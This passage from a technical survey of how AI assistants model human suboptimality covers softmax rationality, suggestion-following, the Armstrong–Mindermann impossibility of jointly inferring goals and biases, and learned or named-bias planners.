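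The evidence from real people is more mixed. Jacob and colleagues applied the method to human chess games and to a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out. In the colour game, a player's budget is the number of rounds of reasoning they do about the listener. A player with a larger budget may call a purple patch "blue" because another patch is a more obvious purple, as someone trying to teach would. Across their three tasks, the new model matched or outperformed softmax. The budgets also correlated with players' skill and task difficulty.

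An assistant could use an inferred budget to choose what kind of help to give. Someone who can't see far enough ahead to find the orange star may need only a hint about the first turn. Jacob and colleagues suggest this use, but their experiments measure how well the model explains and predicts behaviour.

### People who don't take advice

The models so far describe what people do without help. An assistant that can only make suggestions also needs to predict whether the person will follow them. Dieckow and Murena (2026) show in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that good advice can make things worse if the person follows only some of it.

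In their example, going left earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced person goes left at the first choice, but would choose at random if they reached the second.

Suppose that the assistant recommends the best plan, and the person follows each suggestion with probability α. The expected result is:

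(1 − α)/2 + α²

| Chance of following each suggestion | Result with advice to go right | Result without advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

When α is below one half, advising the person to go right does harm because it leads them to a choice they can't handle alone. The assistant should recommend going left, even though a perfect player would go right.

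The assistant doesn't know in advance how the person behaves or how often they accept advice, so it infers both while helping. If it has suggested action â, the probability that the person takes action a is:

α × [1 if a = â, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) × π_H(a | s)

Here π_H is what the person does when they ignore the advice. After each action, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It then draws several possible people from this belief, works out the best advice for each, and suggests one of the results at random. The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* also learns about the person during the task, but by estimating the rewards they seem to pursue. Dieckow and Murena estimate the person's policy directly, which allows for behaviour that no reward would explain.

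In tests, the assistant advised simulated people who crossed a grid to a known target while some landmarks attracted them and others put them off. When people followed at most 30% of the advice, the assistant did significantly better than one that always recommended the best plan for a perfect player. It did as well as an assistant that knew the person's behaviour from the start. When people became less willing to take advice over time, it saved its suggestions for the most important moments.

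The most harmful error was to assume that people would follow advice much more often than they did. Overestimating β is a similar error, because it also makes the assistant rely on the person to do the right thing later. Dieckow and Murena didn't compare their model with softmax or test it on real people. Their results show that an assistant benefits from knowing how a person falls short of the best plan, but they don't show which way of modeling this is best.

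### The case for softmax

The strongest alternative models in Minecraft needed recordings of people doing the same task with their goal displayed. Designers rarely have these for a new task. Even with the recordings, the imitation model needed careful training to avoid memorising its small set of games. Removing dropout, a standard safeguard against memorisation, raised the model's cross-entropy from 1.89 to 2.56.

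Softmax needs only a reward function and a way to compute Q-values. A designer who changes a kitchen's layout can recompute the Q-values and get new predictions immediately, whereas an imitation model may fail outside the situations it learned from. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge this advantage and say that softmax can predict well with little data when people are close to optimal. Their own model keeps much of the advantage because it also works from a known reward, but its training is prone to instability and takes somewhat more computation than usual.

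Softmax is also easy to calibrate because it has only one parameter. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, calibrating it helped even when the simulated people were short-sighted. A model with separate parameters for risk, planning and beliefs needs more evidence, and an assistant that has watched someone for a minute may not have enough. The more detailed model is worth using only if the gain from it outweighs the errors in estimating its parameters.

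Several of the alternatives build on softmax. The model of repeated mistakes applies it to policies, and the limited-planning model to the search. In the maze test by Jacob and colleagues, the simulated people chose by softmax after they finished thinking. LESS keeps the exponential but gives similar options less weight. A designer can therefore start with softmax and change the part that fails: the values if people avoid risk, the Q-values if they misunderstand the controls, or the default policy if they have strong habits.

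The designer also needs to consider how the assistant will use the model. CLIPS, for example, can help sensibly with a softmax model because it gets much of its evidence from the person's instructions. If asking a question or waiting does little harm, a rough model may be enough. A rough model is more likely to fail when the assistant has to act quickly alongside someone, as in Overcooked.

### Language models as simulated people

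Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots with assistance games in which a language model would play the human. The designer would give this model a written task description and prompt it to act like a person who wants the task done. The model would then talk to the assistant, and another language model would judge afterward whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant wouldn't see the description, so it would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear.

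They also outline a programming version, in which the goal is a set of tests the finished code must pass. If the simulated person can't see some of the tests, the assistant has to look for bugs the person wouldn't notice.

Such a model needs no β and no list of possible goals, and it could represent mistakes that are hard to write as a formula, such as leaving out a detail that seems obvious. But the designer would still have to check that it makes the mistakes real people make, and Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that it may need further training on real conversations. The Minecraft results suggest checking more than its next message, because the model that best predicted people's next action was also much too slow at finishing a house. A simulated user could write convincing messages but explain its task more clearly than most people would, or give up less often. An assistant trained with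 it would then rely on clearer explanations or more persistence than real users provide.

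## Can goals and errors both be learned from behaviour?

Each alternative to softmax assumes that people go wrong in a particular way, such as avoiding risk or not planning far enough ahead. Without such an assumption, an assistant would have to learn people's errors along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the assistant can't learn both from behaviour alone, however much of it the assistant sees.

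### Planners and rewards

They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. Together these produce the person's policy:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the assistant knows the person's whole policy, so it can predict what the person would do in any situation. It still can't work out the person's reward function R, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. To prove this, they choose the planner that produces this policy whatever the reward is.

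In the two-goal example, at least three explanations fit someone who always moves towards A:

| Planner | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | A |
| Always takes the worst action | B |
| Moves towards A whatever the reward | Anything, or nothing |

All three predict the same moves, so watching for longer can't show which is correct. But an assistant that brings A closer helps the first person and harms the second.

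### Letting β be negative

The same thing happens in the softmax rule if β can be negative, so that worse actions are more likely. At β = −1, a person moves towards the goal they want only 27% of the time. Someone who wants B and has β = −1 therefore moves towards A 73% of the time, exactly like someone who wants A and has β = 1. In general:

P(towards A | wants A, β) = P(towards A | wants B, −β)

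The same ambiguity arises when developers allow raters to have a negative β.

Suppose both goals are equally likely and β is either 1 or −1. The table shows the assistant's belief that the person wants A.

| Prior probability that β = 1 | A leads by 1 move | A leads by 5 | A leads by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 68% | 89% | 90% |
| 100% | 73% | 99.3% | above 99.9% |

In the second row, the belief in A approaches 90% but never exceeds it, because the moves give no evidence about the sign of β. An assistant that waits until it is more than 90% sure would never help.

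### Does the simplest explanation win?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as is usually advised, doesn't pick out the true planner and reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair.

Their argument is strongest for the reversed pair. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward changes the program's length only slightly, and whether the original or the reversed pair is shorter depends on the programming language.

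They also consider the planner that ignores rewards. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, and this one contains little else, so it is close to the simplest possible. They then argue that the true pair of planner and reward is more complex. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and a true account would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine.

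This last step is a conjecture, and the argument for it isn't very convincing. The true pair is surely complicated, but so is the behaviour it produces, and the shortest program that generates that behaviour may use the person's real goals and habits of thought. The explanation that ignores rewards would then have to include that program and would be slightly longer. But this objection doesn't affect the reversed pair, which is enough to show that the assistant can't work out what to do from simplicity alone.

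### What a positive β assumes

At β = 0 the softmax rule gives random choice, and raising β raises the expected value of the person's choice unless all the actions are equally good. Assuming a positive β therefore means assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want whenever the choice matters.

This is sometimes false. The person in the earlier example who mixed up two buttons usually pressed the wrong one. If their β is 3, they behave exactly like someone who knows the buttons and has β = −3.

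One view is that the assumption rests on evidence. People who say they are hungry usually find food, and people who are offered points in a game usually score some. A creature that reliably worked against its own needs wouldn't survive long. These observations take some goals for granted, since a player who hated points but acted against their own goals would score just as many. But a similar doubt applies to physics, where we could replace the laws with a list of everything that happens. Physicists still learn from experiments despite that possibility.

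Another view is that the link between what people want and what they tend to do is a convention. If wanting A just means tending to bring A about, then someone who "wants B" but moves towards A in all circumstances is just someone who wants A, under a different label. Dragan presents the claim that humans have intent as an inductive bias, a restriction on which policies the robot considers. On this view, we should judge the restriction by how well the robot performs with it. The difficulty with defining wanting this way is that people can tend to do things they don't want to do, such as smoking every day while wishing to quit.

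Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and compare their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. In the smoker's case, an assistant that treats smoking as a preference will fetch cigarettes, and one that treats it as a weakness will hide them, yet both may predict the person's smoking equally well. Choosing between them means deciding which of the person's motives to serve. People disagree about this, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the same person's view of what is rational can change.

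However, behaviour isn't the only possible evidence. In another of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet with a strong poker hand. She may want to win the money and have judged from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Someone who could read the program she was running would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. Doing the same with a brain would require knowing what its parts represent.

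The conventional view seems adequate for the overall sign of β, since it is hard to say what would make the reversed description of a person true. It works less well for particular biases. Whether to help the smoker smoke, for example, is a real question that seems hard to answer without a value judgement.

### Inferring named biases

An assistant can keep the assumption that β is positive and learn only which of a few known biases a person has. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) extends a softmax model to let the person have false beliefs and discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, so their preference reverses as the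 dates approach.

A *naive* planner doesn't foresee this reversal. They set off for a vegetarian café but go into a donut shop on the way. A *sophisticated* planner expects to be tempted and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer the person's tastes, beliefs, discounting, noise level and type of planning.

In one test, a person ate at the donut shop twice and once took the long way to the café. The model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, whereas a model that left out the bias inferred that they preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 (54%) said that the person preferred the café. This result can't be distinguished from an even split, but it suggests that many people don't simply infer a preference from the most frequent choice.

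People's inferences also depend on what else they know. In one experiment, 120 participants had already seen the walker go to the café twice and knew that the walker had accurate information. They rated explanations involving temptation highest. In a second experiment, participants had no such information and more often gave explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences than on temptation. The model matched people on the three most plausible explanations.

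These experiments compare the model with human judgement, not with anyone's true preferences. Evans and colleagues accept that the field needs a better standard.

The list of biases may also leave out the one that explains a person's behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an assistant that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that they enjoy writing late at night. Research on named biases continues; for instance, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) covers biases in attention.

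### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner without listing any biases. They trained a neural network to predict what a person will do, given a map and a reward function. They could then infer a person's reward function by adjusting it until the network's predictions matched the person's behaviour.

To get around the impossibility result, they assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and add one of two further assumptions:

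- *Some rewards are known.* The network first learns the planner from tasks with known rewards, then uses it to infer the rewards in other tasks.
- *People are close to optimal.* The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner in simulated tasks, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested both methods on 12 simulated people in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. Six had no random noise: a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would lead. The other six were the same planners with softmax noise. For each simulated person, both methods received 8,000 policies, and the first method also received the rewards for 7,000 of them.

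The table gives the average reward from acting on the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect choice | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes softmax | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Planner learned without that start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
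| Exact planning, no learning | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming either standard model. Without the near-optimal start, however, the method inferred almost useless rewards, though it still predicted behaviour very well. When the person was a perfect planner, it predicted 72% of their moves in mazes with new walls, compared with 62% for the planner learned from known rewards. This illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a model can predict what someone will do very well while learning almost nothing about what they want.

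Shah and colleagues conclude that learning people's biases helps much less than replacing exact planning with a neural network hurts. Their figures support this only for people whose choices had no noise. When choices were noisy, exact planning did much worse than either learned planner, presumably because it assumed nearly perfect choice. They didn't report an exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise, which would have been a fairer comparison. All the people were simulated, and real people may plan differently in different tasks.

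*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does without a planner. It trains a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards, so that the network learns to infer what people want directly from what they do. In the two-goal example, if people who wanted A usually moved towards B, the network would learn that a move towards B indicates wanting A. The known rewards determine the sign of β, so the method doesn't need to assume it.

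Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data no method can do better on average than theirs, provided that people behave the same way during training and use, including in the errors they make. Their method scored close to the maximum on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues.

### What extra evidence can settle

The most direct way to determine the sign of β is to observe someone whose goal is known. If someone who wants A makes 5 right moves out of 20, the best estimate of β is −1.1, and the assistant can use this estimate when it doesn't know the person's goal. This works only if the person observed has actually adopted the known goal.

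Observing a person in several tasks helps separate their goals from their errors if the goal is known in at least one task and the person plans the same way in the others. Without a known goal, a planner that minimises reward, paired with rewards of the opposite sign, fits the behaviour in every task just as well. Even with both conditions met, this may not be enough if the person is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who improve over time. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring their preferences and shows that no guarantees are possible in other cases.

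The assistant can also ask the person what they want. Suppose it has watched so many moves towards A that only two explanations remain: the person wants A and has β = 1, or wants B and has β = −1. Watching more moves cannot show which is right. If the two are equally likely and the person answers questions correctly 95% of the time, a single answer of "A" raises the assistant's belief that the person wants A from 50% to 95%.

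This works only because the assistant assumes that people answer questions reliably. If their answers might also be reversed, asking them would give the assistant no new information. Learning from stated preferences therefore requires a model of the human too. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a person compares outcomes they can only partly see. Their comparisons reveal how they value the outcomes, up to an added constant, but only if they choose by softmax and the learner knows how they form their beliefs.

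Finally, the assistant can change what happens to the person and see how they react. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone learning which of several options pays off most often. Suppose two options succeed 20% and 60% of the time, but the person mistakes half of the failures for successes. They will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose options succeed 60% and 80% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices, and doesn't know the true success rates, can't tell the two people apart.

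Biechy and colleagues prove that deliberately making an option fail can expose confirmation bias, where people discount failures more the surer they are of success. After enough failures, an unbiased person gives up on the option, while a sufficiently confident person with this bias keeps choosing it. The test can't detect a bias that makes someone overlook some successes but notice every failure, because that person reacts to the forced failures just as an unbiased person would. It also requires the assistant to make things go wrong for the person it is supposed to help, although Biechy and colleagues describe a milder version that never overrides the person's choices.
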